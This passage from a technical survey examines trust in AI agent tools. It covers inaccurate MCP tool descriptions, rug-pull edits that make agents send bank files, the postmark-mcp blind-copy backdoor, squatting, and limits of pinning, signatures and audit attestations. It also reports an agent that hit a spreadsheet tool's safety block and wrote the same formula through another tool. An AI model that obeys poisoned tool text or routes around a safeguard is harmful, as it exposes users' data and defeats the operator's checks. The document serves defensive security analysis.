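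Companies' official servers did not do better than community ones by a statistically significant margin. PayPal's server described its create_invoice tool as "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." A model cannot determine from that text whether the tool also emails the customer or whether anyone can cancel the invoice afterwards.

Security information is especially rare in tool descriptions. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that only 7% of 1,856 tools had security information in their main description, and only 1.83% of parameter descriptions included it. Taint-style vulnerabilities arise when untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command, without adequate checks. If the description omits where a parameter's value ends up, a model has little indication that the value needs careful handling.

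Other descriptions are simply wrong or incomplete. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), which covers 10,831 MCP servers, counts 3,449 cases where a description gives the wrong meaning for a parameter and 3,093 where it leaves out information about what the tool returns.

Vague parameters can also cause an agent to request or send too much data. Hasan and colleagues describe a stock price tool whose description mentions "start and end" but defines no such parameters and gives no date format. In their scenario, an agent that needs prices for one month uses a broader setting instead and downloads several years of data. With a remote tool, an agent that guesses in a similar way could upload a whole folder of invoices when the task needed only one.

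Fuller descriptions help somewhat. When Hasan and colleagues had a model rewrite the tool descriptions in a benchmark of 231 tasks, the success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points across four models. The median number of steps also rose by 67%, and results got worse in four of the 24 combinations of model and subject area. For three of the models, the baseline came from an earlier study, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. Fuller descriptions also may not be more accurate, since a publisher can describe in detail a feature that doesn't exist.

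### Comparing descriptions with code

Finding false descriptions requires reading the code. Shi and colleagues built DCIChecker, a program that collects a tool's description and the code behind it, including helper functions. It asks a language model whether the two agree, then asks it to look for disagreements, because models tend to favour whichever answer a question suggests. If the two answers conflict, it uses a third prompt to decide between them.

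DCIChecker, applied to 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers, found that 9.93% of the tools, or about 1,900, did not match their descriptions. A small fraction of the servers accounted for most of these mismatches. The most common problem was overclaiming, where a tool does less than described. The silent uploads that worry security teams were less common.

In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 10,240 whole servers from three marketplaces. Their program, MCPDiFF, traces the chains of function calls in a server's code and uses language models to summarise what each chain does and what the server's documentation describes. It then converts the summaries into vectors and computes how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers.

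| Share of the code's functions that the documentation covers | Servers |
|---|---|
| All | 5,303 |
| 80% to just under 100% | 3,544 |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 |
| Less than 40% | 314 |

Li and colleagues describe the bottom two groups as substantial mismatches. These groups make up 13.6% of the servers, which the paper rounds to "approximately 13%". This figure is not comparable to DCIChecker's 9.93% because it is a share of servers instead of tools, and because Li and colleagues deliberately exclude overclaiming, the most common fault in the DCIChecker study. They also report no test of MCPDiFF's accuracy against human judgement.

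A bigger difficulty in interpreting the result is that MCPDiFF reads files such as the README, the introductory page that a developer writes for people. The model reads the tool descriptions that the server sends, which may be more complete. In one of the study's examples, the documentation for longport-mcp, which connects agents to a stockbroker's trading interface, omits functions that submit and cancel orders. This could easily mislead someone deciding whether to install the server, but the model may still see both functions in the tool list. In another example, the code of mcpx-py contains an undocumented function that can shut down any process on the computer, but its presence in the code doesn't mean that an agent can call it.

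A server's popularity is a poor guide to the accuracy of its description. Of the 105 servers with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub (roughly, bookmarks by other users), 26 fell in the bottom two groups, or about 25%, compared with 13.6% of servers with fewer than ten stars. None of the 19 most popular servers fell in the lowest group, however. The sample of popular servers is also small, and large projects may have more functions than their READMEs list.

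### Writing the description from the code

A client could also discard the publisher's description and write its own. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this in three stages.

TRUSTDESC starts by finding the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. It follows every call from there and removes code the tool can never reach. For example, the code for a research-paper search tool includes a filter by year, but the tool never passes a year to it. A model that read all the code might wrongly list the filter as a feature.

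Next, a language model writes a summary, a list of functions and an input schema from the remaining code. The publisher also wrote the code and may have planted advertising in it, so TRUSTDESC deletes all comments, shortens long names to 20 characters, and filters out promotional words such as "best".

Finally, TRUSTDESC tests the new description. It turns each claim into a small task, has an agent carry it out with the tool, and has a model judge the log. In one case, according to the draft description, a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The test produced an error, so TRUSTDESC deleted the claim and specified that formulas must begin with an equals sign.

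Ye and colleagues tested the program on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the generated ones. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the generated descriptions are at least as usable as the developers' own. Generating each description with Gemini 3 Flash took about 26 seconds and cost just over one cent. The researchers also tried the program on seven published examples of poisoned tools, and none of the planted instructions or promotional terms appeared in the new descriptions.

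An attacker who can alter a tool's code still has some influence over whether an agent chooses it. Ye and colleagues had a model repeatedly rename functions and variables to make a tool sound better, then offered the agent a choice between the altered tool and the original. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would be chance, and the rate did not rise steadily over the rounds.

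Omissions in a tool's description can undermine the tool's own safeguards. The spreadsheet tool blocks certain risky formulas, but its original description did not mention this. When the agent hit the resulting error, it used a different tool to write the same formula without the check. With the generated description, the agent could reject the task before making any call.

TRUSTDESC does not protect against malicious code. Ye and colleagues assume that the code contains no overtly malicious behaviour and leave detecting it to malware scanners. TRUSTDESC also discards claims that it cannot test by running the tool, so a secret upload that does not affect the tool's answer might disappear from the description, even if the model detected it in the code.

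TRUSTDESC also cannot be used on a remote server whose code is hidden, because the client receives only the server's tool definitions and its answers to calls. Even if the publisher posts source code on GitHub, the client cannot tell whether the server is running that code. Ye and colleagues exclude remote tools for this reason. They first sampled 20 servers, then dropped eight that were remote or required a paid account.

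That leaves out a large share of tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of the public MCP registry in August 2026, covers 72,606 version records from 21,643 servers. Of these records, 73.1% list an installable package, 35.9% list a remote address, and some list both. Remote servers are probably even more common among the tools that agents find and call during a task, because they require no installation.

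### One tool, two changes

A tool's description can become inaccurate after approval. Suppose the furniture company approved Harrow's invoice reader in March, when the server did what its description said. The client stored the server's address and marked it as approved.

In April, an intruder takes over the server and edits the description to add a request for the company's file of supplier bank accounts. The model receives the new text at the start of the next session and includes the file in its call. Nobody at the company has approved the new description, but the client checks only that the server's address is on its list. Security writers call this kind of change a rug pull.

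The client could have caught the edit by storing a cryptographic hash in March. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. The check is simple:

```
approved = hash(name, description, input schema)   in March
current  = hash(name, description, input schema)   today
allow the tool only if current = approved
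```

In May, the intruder restores the original description and instead changes the server's code to alter the bank account on a few large invoices. The name, description and schema are the same as in March, so the hashes match and the client allows the call. Hashing a tool's definition cannot reveal a change in the server's behavior, because the hash doesn't cover the server's code.

The public MCP registry would not have shown either change. According to the census in *Same Name, Different Server*, none of the registry's 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the format has no place for one. Only someone who connected to the server earlier and kept a copy of a tool's description can tell whether it has changed.

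### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, an update to an email tool for agents exposed its users' email. The tool, an npm package for JavaScript called postmark-mcp, sent email through the delivery service Postmark, but Postmark had not made it. According to Koi Security, the company that discovered the attack, the first 15 versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the publisher controlled.

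Senders and recipients were unlikely to notice, because messages arrived as usual and recipients cannot see who received a blind copy. Koi reported that its scanning software had flagged a change in the package's behaviour, which led its researchers to the added line. The publisher then deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but installed copies could keep sending emails to him. Postmark said it was not involved and advised users to remove the package, check their email logs, and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

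The number of victims is uncertain. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week and estimated that a fifth were in active use, which would mean around 300 organisations. That fraction was a guess, and automated systems account for many npm downloads.

A user who had pinned the package to version 1.0.15 would have kept the clean code. A hash of the tool's description would not have detected the change, because the new line was in the code that sent the email. Koi could examine the published package, but if the same publisher had offered a remote server, he could have added the line without releasing anything that an outsider could compare with the previous version.

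### What pinning can catch

Pinning means recording something about a tool at approval and refusing anything that differs. How much this protects depends on what the client records.

A version pin makes the installer use one release, such as 1.0.15, instead of the latest. It works only if the package registry keeps serving the same files under that number. A pinned hash of the package's files lets the client check for itself that they haven't changed. Either pin can miss changes in dependencies, the other packages a tool needs to run. A lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, lets the installer catch most of these changes.

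Under ETDI, which Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed in 2025, a tool's publisher gives each definition a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, then signs it with a private key. The client verifies the signature and records what the user approved. The user must approve any new version or additional permission, and an edit by someone without the key fails the signature check. ETDI would have stopped the April edit to Harrow's description, unless the intruder had also obtained Harrow's key, but not the May change, because the intruder did not alter the signed definition.

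| What the client pins | Local package | Skill file | Remote server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | Keeps out new releases, but dependencies may change | Works only if the host never changes a numbered version | Records the version that the server reports, which may not match its code |
| Hash of the definition | Catches a changed name, description or schema, but not changed code | Misses changes in the full instructions and scripts | Catches a changed name, description or schema, but not changed code |
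| Hash of all files | Catches any change in the files it covers | Catches any change in the instructions or included scripts | Impossible, because the client never receives the files |
| Signed, versioned definition (ETDI) | Catches unsigned edits and holds new versions for approval, but misses changed code | Outside ETDI's design, which covers tools | Catches unsigned edits and holds new versions for approval, but misses changed code |

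Skills benefit most from a hash of all their files, because their written instructions largely determine what the agent does. The hash protects less if those instructions include reading a web page, since the page's owner can change it at any time.

Even a pinned local tool can start to give different answers. In *PROBEID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 MCP servers over eleven weeks. They pinned each server to an exact version, but seven tools' responses still changed by more than their normal variation. Three were weather tools with legitimate content updates. A fourth recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and by day 55 its responses had reached the maximum distance from the originals on the researchers' scale. The wording of the other three tools' error messages changed after a reinstallation, because their software kit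 accepted a wide range of versions of another package.

Chen and colleagues found no evidence of malice in any of these cases. A lockfile would probably have prevented the changes that appeared after reinstallation, but pinning a weather tool's version cannot stop the weather data from changing. Many local MCP servers are small programs that pass requests to a company's online service, so their users also depend on remote code.

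Pinning also blocks security fixes if the client refuses every new version, so someone eventually has to decide whether to accept an update. For a local package, a reviewer can compare the old and new code, as Koi did with postmark-mcp. But the operator of a remote server can change its code without offering the client an update. The client can then only look for signs of a change in the server's answers, for example by repeating requests whose correct answers it already knows.

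## What publisher identity proves

Pinning protects an agent only against changes to a tool that someone has already approved. When an agent finds a new tool mid-task, such as an invoice reader, the client has no earlier version to compare it with, and its decision depends largely on who published the tool. Squatters exploit this by listing a capability under a name or description that imitates another publisher's. The postmark-mcp package was a case of squatting on a company's name.

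### Names tied to domains and accounts

ARD resists squatting by putting the publisher's domain inside each identifier. Northfield's invoice reader is identified as urn:air:northfield.example:finance:invoice-reader. (A URN, or Uniform Resource Name, is a lasting label that doesn't depend on a thing's current address.) The domain name system (DNS) assigns each domain to one holder at a time, so only one publisher can validly claim that identifier, and no committee has to hand out names. Bu and colleagues give the example of an untrusted publisher who lists a tax agent under google.com. A registry or client reads google.com from the identifier, looks for cryptographic proof from that domain, such as a certificate, and rejects the capability if it finds none.

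The official MCP Registry checks that a publisher controls either an account or a domain. Under the rules it launched with in September 2025, a publisher who logs in through GitHub can use names that begin with io.github and the account's name. A publisher who proves control of the domain northfield.example, through a DNS record or a file on its website, can use names that begin with the domain in reverse order, example.northfield. Both checks stop a stranger from taking an exact name, but neither confirms that the publisher is a company called Northfield. When a GitHub user renames an account, a stranger can also claim the old account name.

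ARD doesn't protect the display name in this way. The owner of northfield-invoices.example can't use Northfield's identifier, but can still call the tool "Northfield Invoice Reader". People and models usually identify companies by brand name, so something has to match "Northfield" to a domain. Bu and colleagues expect registries to do this for short handles such as Assistant@Acme, and perhaps to show the result with a "verified Acme shield". A registry that matched "Acme" to the wrong domain would put the shield on a squatter's tool.

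The domain may also identify a host instead of the tool's developer. In an example for version 0.91, *Publish an Agentic Resource Discovery Manifest with Zuplo* (martyn, 2026) lists a demonstration server under a subdomain of zuplo.dev that the hosting company Zuplo provides for testing. Martyn advises publishers to switch to their own domain for production. An example in the AI Catalog draft names the Model Context Protocol project as the publisher of a server for Brave's search engine, apparently because the project's registry lists the server.

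The publisher identity rules in Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) fit small publishers badly. Alice, the solo developer in the May draft's example, publishes her catalog through GitHub Pages, which serves websites from github.io. The catalog's identifiers are under hf.co and github.com, which she does not control. A registry that strictly applied the hosting rule in ARD's FAQ would have to reject her catalog, because it has no trust manifest to provide a cryptographic link instead.

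### Verifying a trust manifest

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The publisher signs data with a private key and keeps that key secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the data hasn't changed since. Suppose Northfield extends its trust manifest so that clients can make this check:

```json
"trustManifest": {
  "identity": "https://northfield.example/.well-known/jwks.json",
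  "attestations": [
    {
      "type": "publisher-identity",
      "uri": "https://northfield.example/publisher.jwt",
      "mediaType": "application/jwt"
    }
  ],
  "signature": "HEADER..SIGNATURE"
}
```

The client starts by checking that the manifest belongs to the entry. In ARD, the domain in the identity must match the domain in the identifier, and here both are northfield.example. *I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider*, a developer's account, confirms that version 0.91 has this rule and that the official test tool checks it.

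Next, the client finds the public key. The May version of ARD leaves this step to the AI Catalog draft. The draft's June 2026 text has four methods, and which one the client uses depends on the form of the identity.

| Identity | Where the client gets the key | Practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| DID, such as did:web:northfield.example | From a "DID document" that lists the holder's keys | For did:web, the document is on the domain's own website |
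| HTTPS address | From a file of public keys at that address | The file is often on the same server as the catalog |
| SPIFFE ID, such as spiffe://northfield.example/invoices | From a certificate supplied by the SPIFFE Workload API | Programs reach this API on their own machine, so an outside client can't query Northfield's |
| DNS name | From the website's TLS certificate, or through a DNS record | A renewed certificate often has a new key, which would break old signatures |

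*Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2022) defines a DID as a label whose holder can prove control of it without anyone else's permission. One of the many kinds, did:web, relies on an ordinary domain. SPIFFE is a standard that gives each running program in an organisation its own identity and certificate. TLS is the encryption behind HTTPS, and a TLS certificate ties a public key to a domain.

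The client then has to recreate the exact bytes that Northfield signed. Two JSON files can hold the same data but differ in field order or spacing. The client removes the signature field and applies the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which puts the fields in a fixed order and strips optional spaces.

Finally, the client checks the signature itself. The format is a JSON Web Signature (JWS), which normally has three parts separated by full stops: a header, the signed content and the signature. A detached signature leaves the middle part empty because the client already has the content.

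```
payload = JCS(trust manifest without its signature field)
input   = base64url(header) + "." + base64url(payload)
valid   = verify(public key, input, signature)
```

Base64url is a way to write any data in plain letters and digits. If the signature is valid, someone with the private key signed exactly these fields.

### Where the two drafts conflict

The AI Catalog draft is stricter than ARD, requiring an entry's identity to be identical to its identifier. If they differ, a client must reject the manifest. A client that enforced this rule would reject Northfield's manifest. It would also reject the travel agent in ARD's May draft, because that agent's identifier starts with urn:ai:acme.com and its identity starts with spiffe://acme.com.

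A publisher can satisfy the stricter rule by repeating the identifier as the identity, as the AI Catalog draft does in its own examples. One is a signed bundle of finance tools with the identity urn:acme:plugin:finance-suite. But the draft gives no method for finding a key when the identity is a URN, so a client that follows the text can't check the signature. The entry also names no publisher whose key the client could try, and trying the key of the catalog's operator would be a guess.

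The publisher could instead use a DID as both identifier and identity, but ARD requires the identifier to be a URN. If ARD's May draft and the AI Catalog draft are taken literally, no entry can comply with both and carry a signature that a client can check. Most developers will probably follow ARD's looser rule, as 0xinsider's developer did. He gave the site's home page as the identity, which is enough to match the domain. To sign the manifest, he would need to either put a key file at that address or use a different identity.

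Another weakness of the URNs in the AI Catalog draft is that the "acme" in urn:acme:plugin:finance-suite is not a domain, and any publisher can write it. ARD requires a full domain name, which a registry can check.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Google describes the trust manifest as ARD's cryptographic layer for proving an agent's authenticity. Under the AI Catalog draft, the manifest's signature covers only the manifest itself, not the tool's name, description, sample queries or address, which are elsewhere in the entry. As specification.website points out, someone could change the address to that of a hostile server and the signature would still be valid.

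An attacker might not even need access to Northfield's website. Suppose the owner of northfield-invoices.example copies Northfield's entry, including the identifier and the signed manifest, and replaces only the address. The domains in the identifier and the identity match, and the signature is valid because Northfield made it. The registry or client would detect the fraud only if it noticed that the catalog is not on northfield.example. ARD's FAQ allows a cryptographic tie in place of hosting, and a registry that treated the copied signature as such a tie would list the impostor's server under Northfield's name.

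A certificate that the server presents during the connection is much harder to copy, because the server must prove that it holds the private key. Bu and colleagues mention such certificates as proof of identity. A client could also require the tool's address to be on the publisher's domain, though this would exclude honest publishers who use another company's hosting.

The AI Catalog draft offers a partial remedy by letting a publisher put a hash in the signed manifest. The client fetches the document at the entry's address and rejects it if the hash doesn't match. The hash is optional, and for a remote MCP server it covers only the document that tells clients how to connect.

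An A2A agent card is the JSON document in which an agent lists its name, skills and address. Since version 0.3 of the protocol, released in July 2025, publishers have been able to sign the whole card, so changing the address invalidates the signature. The client still has to decide whose key to accept. The signature's JWS header can contain a URL for the key, so an impostor can write a new card that points the client to their own key.

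specification.website used to sign its own trust manifest but has withdrawn the signature, which had the circular weakness it warns about because the key and the catalog were on the same web server. The signature also protected only three fields, none of which ever changed. The site argues that an unsigned catalog served over HTTPS gives the same guarantee, because TLS already proves which domain the file came from.

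That argument works for a client that fetches the catalog from the publisher's domain, but not for one that relies on a registry's copy, because TLS then proves only that the text came from the registry. A signature over the whole entry would reveal any change the registry made, but the trust manifest's signature would not reveal a changed address, which is the change most likely to matter.

A signature is more useful when its key is kept separate from the catalog. specification.website suggests a signed DNS record, separate infrastructure, or a key that the client has stored in advance. A did:web identity alone doesn't provide this separation, because its key is usually on the same website. *AID-1* (2026), a draft submitted in September to the internet standards body IETF, requires a verifier to look up the key through an independent trusted source. If the verifier can't reach a registry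 it needs, it must not allow an action solely because of a key that arrived with the artifact.

Few publishers have reached the point where this matters. API Evangelist found nine catalogs in July 2026 and rated Roboflow's the best. That catalog had a did:web identity for its host and a real security audit, but also a note that the key material for a signature was still pending.

The publisher-identity attestation in Northfield's manifest is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed statement that Northfield publishes this tool. The client verifies the token with the publisher's own public key. This stops a stranger from naming Northfield as the source of a tool, provided the client already knows Northfield's true identifier. It does not prove which company is behind an identifier, because no third party has to examine company records. The owner of northfield-invoices.example can issue an equally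 valid token for that domain, whether or not they have any connection to Northfield.

### Five publishers that pass

The table shows how the checks apply to Northfield and four less reassuring cases, assuming that each publisher keeps its public key on its own website.

| Publisher | Domain check | Signature check | What the client would not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northfield | Passes | Passes | Whether the tool suits the task |
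| Owner of a look-alike domain | Passes for the look-alike domain | Passes with the impostor's key | That the owner has no connection with Northfield |
| Attacker who has taken over Northfield's website | Passes | Passes with the attacker's key | That Northfield has lost control |
| Buyer of Northfield's lapsed domain | Passes | Passes with the buyer's key | That the domain has a new holder |
| Dishonest firm under its true name | Passes | Passes | That the firm intends to steal |

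The web's experience with certificates suggests that the look-alike case will be common. Most TLS certificates require only proof of control over a domain. When free, automated certificates became widely available, phishing sites got them too. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, reported that more than four-fifths of phishing sites used HTTPS by early 2021. Those certificates were valid because the criminals did control the domains, but many users had learned to read the browser's padlock as a sign of an honest site.

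The company name on a certificate does not always identify a single company, because American states keep separate company registers and companies in different states can share a name. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained an Extended Validation certificate, for which the issuer checks company records. The certificate was accurate, but some browsers displayed the same company name for his site as for the payment company Stripe, which is incorporated in Delaware. Chrome and Firefox removed company names from the address bar in 2019.

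A client can check a domain more carefully than a person who glances at an address bar. It can compare domains letter by letter, look up a domain's age, and check it against the supplier's details in the company's accounts. Version 0.91 of Agentic Resource Discovery's specification lists publisher identity among the signals a search service can use, so a registry could rank a new domain lower if it resembles an established one. The May draft does not require this. The comparison is harder when an honest company uses several domains. In the AI Catalog draft's main example, Acme's identity is at acme-corp.com, but its identity token and audit report are at trust.acme.com.

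A hijacked domain is harder to detect because the name is correct. An attacker who controls Northfield's website can rewrite the catalog and replace the key. If Northfield keeps its key elsewhere, the attacker can't sign a new manifest, but can still leave the old one in place and change the unsigned address. An attacker who gets into Northfield's account with its domain registrar can also change its DNS records and obtain new TLS certificates. Harrow's intruder didn't need to do any of this, because changing a server's code doesn't affect any identity check.

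Someone who buys a lapsed domain can take over the ARD identifiers that contain it. In May 2022, a stranger took over a Python package in a similar way, by buying the expired domain behind its developer's email address and using it to reset the developer's password on PyPI, the main index of Python packages. The stranger then released versions of the package, ctx, that collected secrets from users' machines. Bu and colleagues describe the ARD identifier as a permanent name that survives changes of address, but the domain inside it lasts only as long as someone keeps paying for it. If northfield.example lapsed, its buyer would acquire a name that clients and registries may have trusted for years.

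Identity checks do not protect against a dishonest publisher who uses its true name. If the developer of postmark-mcp had signed every release, the signature on the malicious version would have been as valid as the others. *Trust Index Open Specification* (2026), written to complement an identity system for agents, gives the example of an invoicing agent. Another agent can verify the invoicing agent's registration, domain and certificate, but still not know whether to trust it with $50,000.

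### What identity is good for

Most other protections still depend on identity. An audit report or a history of good service is of little use unless the client knows which publisher it concerns. If the furniture company already buys from Northfield and knows its domain, a successful check confirms that the publisher is a firm the company has its own reasons to trust. The look-alike has a different domain, so it can't inherit Northfield's history and has to build a reputation from nothing.

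A verified name also helps after an attack. The furniture company can tell other clients which publisher harmed it, and investigators can ask the domain's registrar or the hosting company for payment records, though these may not identify anyone because a criminal can give false details. Registries can block the domain, but a new one costs a few dollars, so blocking hurts publishers with an established name more than those that don't mind starting again. For payments and confidential files, a list of permitted publishers is safer than a list of banned ones.

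Revocation lets a publisher or registry withdraw an identity when a key has leaked or a domain has changed hands. It works only if clients check for it before they call the tool. *AID-1* defines a record for each key, listing the key's validity dates and a status of active, rotated, revoked or suspended. "Rotated" means the holder has moved to a new key, and "revoked" means clients should stop relying on the key.

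Publisher identity can also show that a tool still comes from the same publisher, and a client can get some of this continuity without new infrastructure. When the furniture company approves Northfield's tool, its client can store Northfield's public key with the domain. A later buyer of the domain would not have the private key, so the client would notice the change. But honest publishers also replace their keys. Northfield would have to sign its new key with the old one, or record the change somewhere that clients trust, so that they don't mistake it for the same attack.

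### Administrators, root registries and public logs

Several proposals add a party that checks identities or records them. The simplest such party is an administrator. In the registry that Narajala, Huang and Habler proposed in 2025 to prevent tool squatting, an administrator approves each tool before agents can find it, and the registry issues short-lived credentials for individual uses. A squatter would have to deceive the person examining the tool rather than a search algorithm that ranks text. This approach suits a company's internal tools. On the open web, the administrator would have to review every new publisher or turn most away, and a small publisher could wait a long time for a decision.

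Large companies can do some of this as a service. Google's Agent Registry assigns names to capabilities and verifies their trust manifests, and Google said in June 2026 that it would soon add authenticated onboarding for publishers. Customers would have less to check themselves but would depend on Google's decisions about which publishers to admit.

OpenAgenet, a proposed shared network, divides the work between several organisations. In *OAN Resource Discovery* (2026), a draft from July, "registrar nodes" register resources, a "root node" verifies the resulting packages, and "discovery nodes" make them searchable. A client should be able to learn which authority accepted a resource, whether the accepted package is current, and whether the discovery service has permission to list it. The permission check would address registries that write their own entries, as ora.ai did for 0xinsider. But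 everyone depends on the root node. A small publisher also can't appear until a registrar accepts it, the kind of gatekeeping ARD's designers wanted to avoid.

Agent Name Service (ANS) keeps domain names as the basis of identity and adds certificates and a public log. It began in 2025 as a draft submitted to the IETF and joined the Linux Foundation on 10 November 2026 with eleven supporting organisations (Linux Foundation, 2026). It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* explains how it works. An operator proves control of a domain and receives certificates for its agent. Each version of the agent gets its own name, such as ans://v1.4.2.travel.example.com. Every registration goes into the public log, and DNS records point other systems to the agent's details and log entry. AGNTCY's directory can already check an agent's ANS identity, and the ANS Finder search service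 works with ARD.

The log is a transparency log, so outsiders can detect an attempt to rewrite its history. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the Merkle root. Changing any old entry would change the root. To prove that a log of n entries contains a particular registration, the operator supplies about log₂(n) hashes, or about 20 for a million entries.

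A dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people. GoDaddy and HOL (Hashgraph Online) drafted a standard under which the operator regularly publishes the log's Merkle root, but not its entries, on a public network so that anyone can compare the root with the log they received.

A public log would help Northfield more than the accounting agent. Northfield could watch for registrations that resemble its name, or for one under its own domain that it never made. But the agent may call the look-alike within seconds, before anyone has read the log. A log entry also proves only that a registration took place, and the look-alike's registration would be as genuine as Northfield's. Separate names for each version also offer limited help, because an intruder like Harrow's would register nothing.

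The burden would fall mainly on small publishers. To use ANS, Alice would have to buy a domain, keep it renewed, maintain its DNS records and register every new version of her weather tool. The fees are small, but the work is continual, and if she missed a renewal, a stranger could take over her identity. A company with an IT department would barely notice the work. Control over the rules is also concentrated for now. It's FOSS reports that GoDaddy, which sells domain names, holds three of the five seats on the ANS steering committee. Elections are due within a year, after which no company may hold half the seats or more.

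The MCP Registry's GitHub login is far easier for someone like Alice, but it shows only that the same account is behind each release. That may be enough for a weather tool that receives a city name. A client about to send supplier invoices could reasonably require a domain and a key that it already has on record.

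## What compliance attestations prove

A furniture company that has never dealt with Northfield gains little from knowing Northfield's domain for certain. It would also want to know whether anyone independent has examined how Northfield protects its customers' files. Businesses have long asked software suppliers for this kind of evidence, usually an auditor's report or a certificate, and the trust manifest can include it in its list of attestations. *The Missing Layer in AI Interoperability* (Jones, 2026) lists questions a client may need to answer about a tool it has found, including whether there are compliance attestations. A client can check that in milliseconds, but it is much harder to establish whether an attestation is relevant to the call the agent is about to make.

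### The attestation object

In *AI Catalog*, an attestation is an object with up to six fields. Northfield's might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "SOC2-Type2",
  "uri": "https://trust.northfield.example/soc2.pdf",
  "mediaType": "application/pdf",
  "digest": "sha256:7d1f...",
  "size": 1843200,
  "description": "SOC 2 Type 2 report for 2025"
}
```

| Field | Required | Content | What a client can check |
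|---|---|---|---|
| type | Yes | A label, such as "SOC2-Type2" or "ISO27001" | Whether it is a label the client looks for |
| uri | Yes | The document's address, or the document itself in encoded form | Whether a document is there |
| mediaType | Yes | The file format | Whether the file has that format |
| digest | No | A hash of the document | Whether the file is the one the publisher named |
| size | No | The length in bytes | Whether the length matches |
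| description | No | A label for people | Nothing |

ARD's May draft has the same fields except size and description. Neither draft has a field for the auditor, the system audited, the period the audit covers, the date it lapses, or whether the auditor has withdrawn the report. A careful publisher can put some of this in the description, and a good report contains most of it, but a client can't rely on either to include it.

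An attestation's type is free text. The drafts give examples but no fixed list, so one publisher may write "SOC2-Type2" and another "SOC 2 Type II". Clients can search by type. Bu and colleagues describe a client that looks for a flight booking agent and accepts only entries with the type "SOC2-Type2". The registry only has to compare two pieces of text, and nothing requires it to open the report. This comparison lets through a publisher who uses the label dishonestly, and it may exclude an honest one who spells it differently.

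A matching hash proves that the fetched file is the one the publisher named. If someone breaks into the server that holds Northfield's reports and swaps the PDF, the client will notice. But Northfield computed the hash itself, and could have done the same for a forged report. If Northfield's report is public, the impostor who owns northfield-invoices.example can list its address and correct hash without forging anything. The client will then fetch a genuine auditor's report about a different company. To catch this, someone has to compare the company named in the PDF with the tool's publisher.

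A signature on the trust manifest covers the list of attestations, but it comes from the publisher, Northfield. It shows that Northfield lists the report, not that an auditor wrote it.

To verify an attestation under the AI Catalog draft, a client fetches the document, compares the digest if there is one, and then validates the document according to its type. The draft's examples of validation are verifying the signature on a JWT and confirming that a PDF certificate is current. It gives no procedure for any particular audit, so a person or a language model has to read the PDF. Using the agent's own model would be risky because the publisher chose the file and could have hidden instructions in it.

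Publishers can also list things that are not audits. In the May draft's example of a travel agent from a large company, the attestations are a set of cryptographic keys, a SOC 2 report, and a page on the company's own site with the type "GDPR", the EU's data protection law. The company presumably wrote that page itself, but it has the same standing in the list as the auditor's report. In a live AI Catalog at veda.ng, the site of researcher Vedang Vatsa, one list of attestations contains only the words "identity" and "open-access". The catalog's entry for the site's own software package also contains the line `"verified": true`, which the publisher wrote, and the AI Catalog draft has no such field.

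The August version of Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) keeps existing entries valid, so an attestation with only a type, an address and a format is still acceptable. ARD now also allows shared vocabularies, so an association of auditors could define terms for issuer, scope and expiry date, and publishers could use them without any change to the standard. Registries would have to add support for those terms before anyone could search by them.

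### What the common claims cover

| Claim | Who stands behind it | What it covers | Period | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | An independent accounting firm | The design of a company's controls for one system | A single date | Mainly customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | An independent accounting firm | The design and operation of those controls | A past period, often 6 to 12 months | Mainly customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement |
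| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | How an organisation manages information security, within a stated scope | Three years, with yearly checks | Usually anyone, though the audit report is private |
| HIPAA "certification" | A private firm | Whatever that firm chose to assess | No official period | Depends on the firm |
| Cyber Resilience Act declaration | The manufacturer, with an outside assessor for some products | One product | The manufacturer updates it as needed | Anyone who gets the product |

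The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for SOC 2. A company's management describes a system and its controls, such as removing a departing employee's access on their last day. An auditor then gives an opinion on the description and the controls. Reports cover security by default, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy or processing integrity. Processing integrity covers whether a system handles data completely and accurately, so it is the most relevant category for checking that an invoice reader returns the right bank account, but Northfield may well have left it out to save money.

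The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system to interpret them, which conflicts with automatic discovery. The Agentic Resource Discovery FAQ describes attestations as references to compliance documents that a client can fetch and check, and both drafts use a SOC 2 report at an ordinary web address as an example. But an agent that has just found Northfield has not signed a confidentiality agreement, so its client would probably reach a login page and be unable to check the report against its digest. A SOC 3 report, a shorter version for the general public, would suit a catalog better, but it leaves out the auditor's individual tests and their results.

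ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An organisation has to assess its risks, choose controls, and regularly review whether they work. ISO writes the standard but does not certify anyone, so the value of a certificate depends on the certification body and on whether a national accreditation body oversees it. It also depends heavily on the scope, because a company can certify one office or one product line and show the same logo on its website as if it had certified everything. The certificate states the scope, and a separate document, the Statement of Applicability, lists the controls the organisation has chosen.

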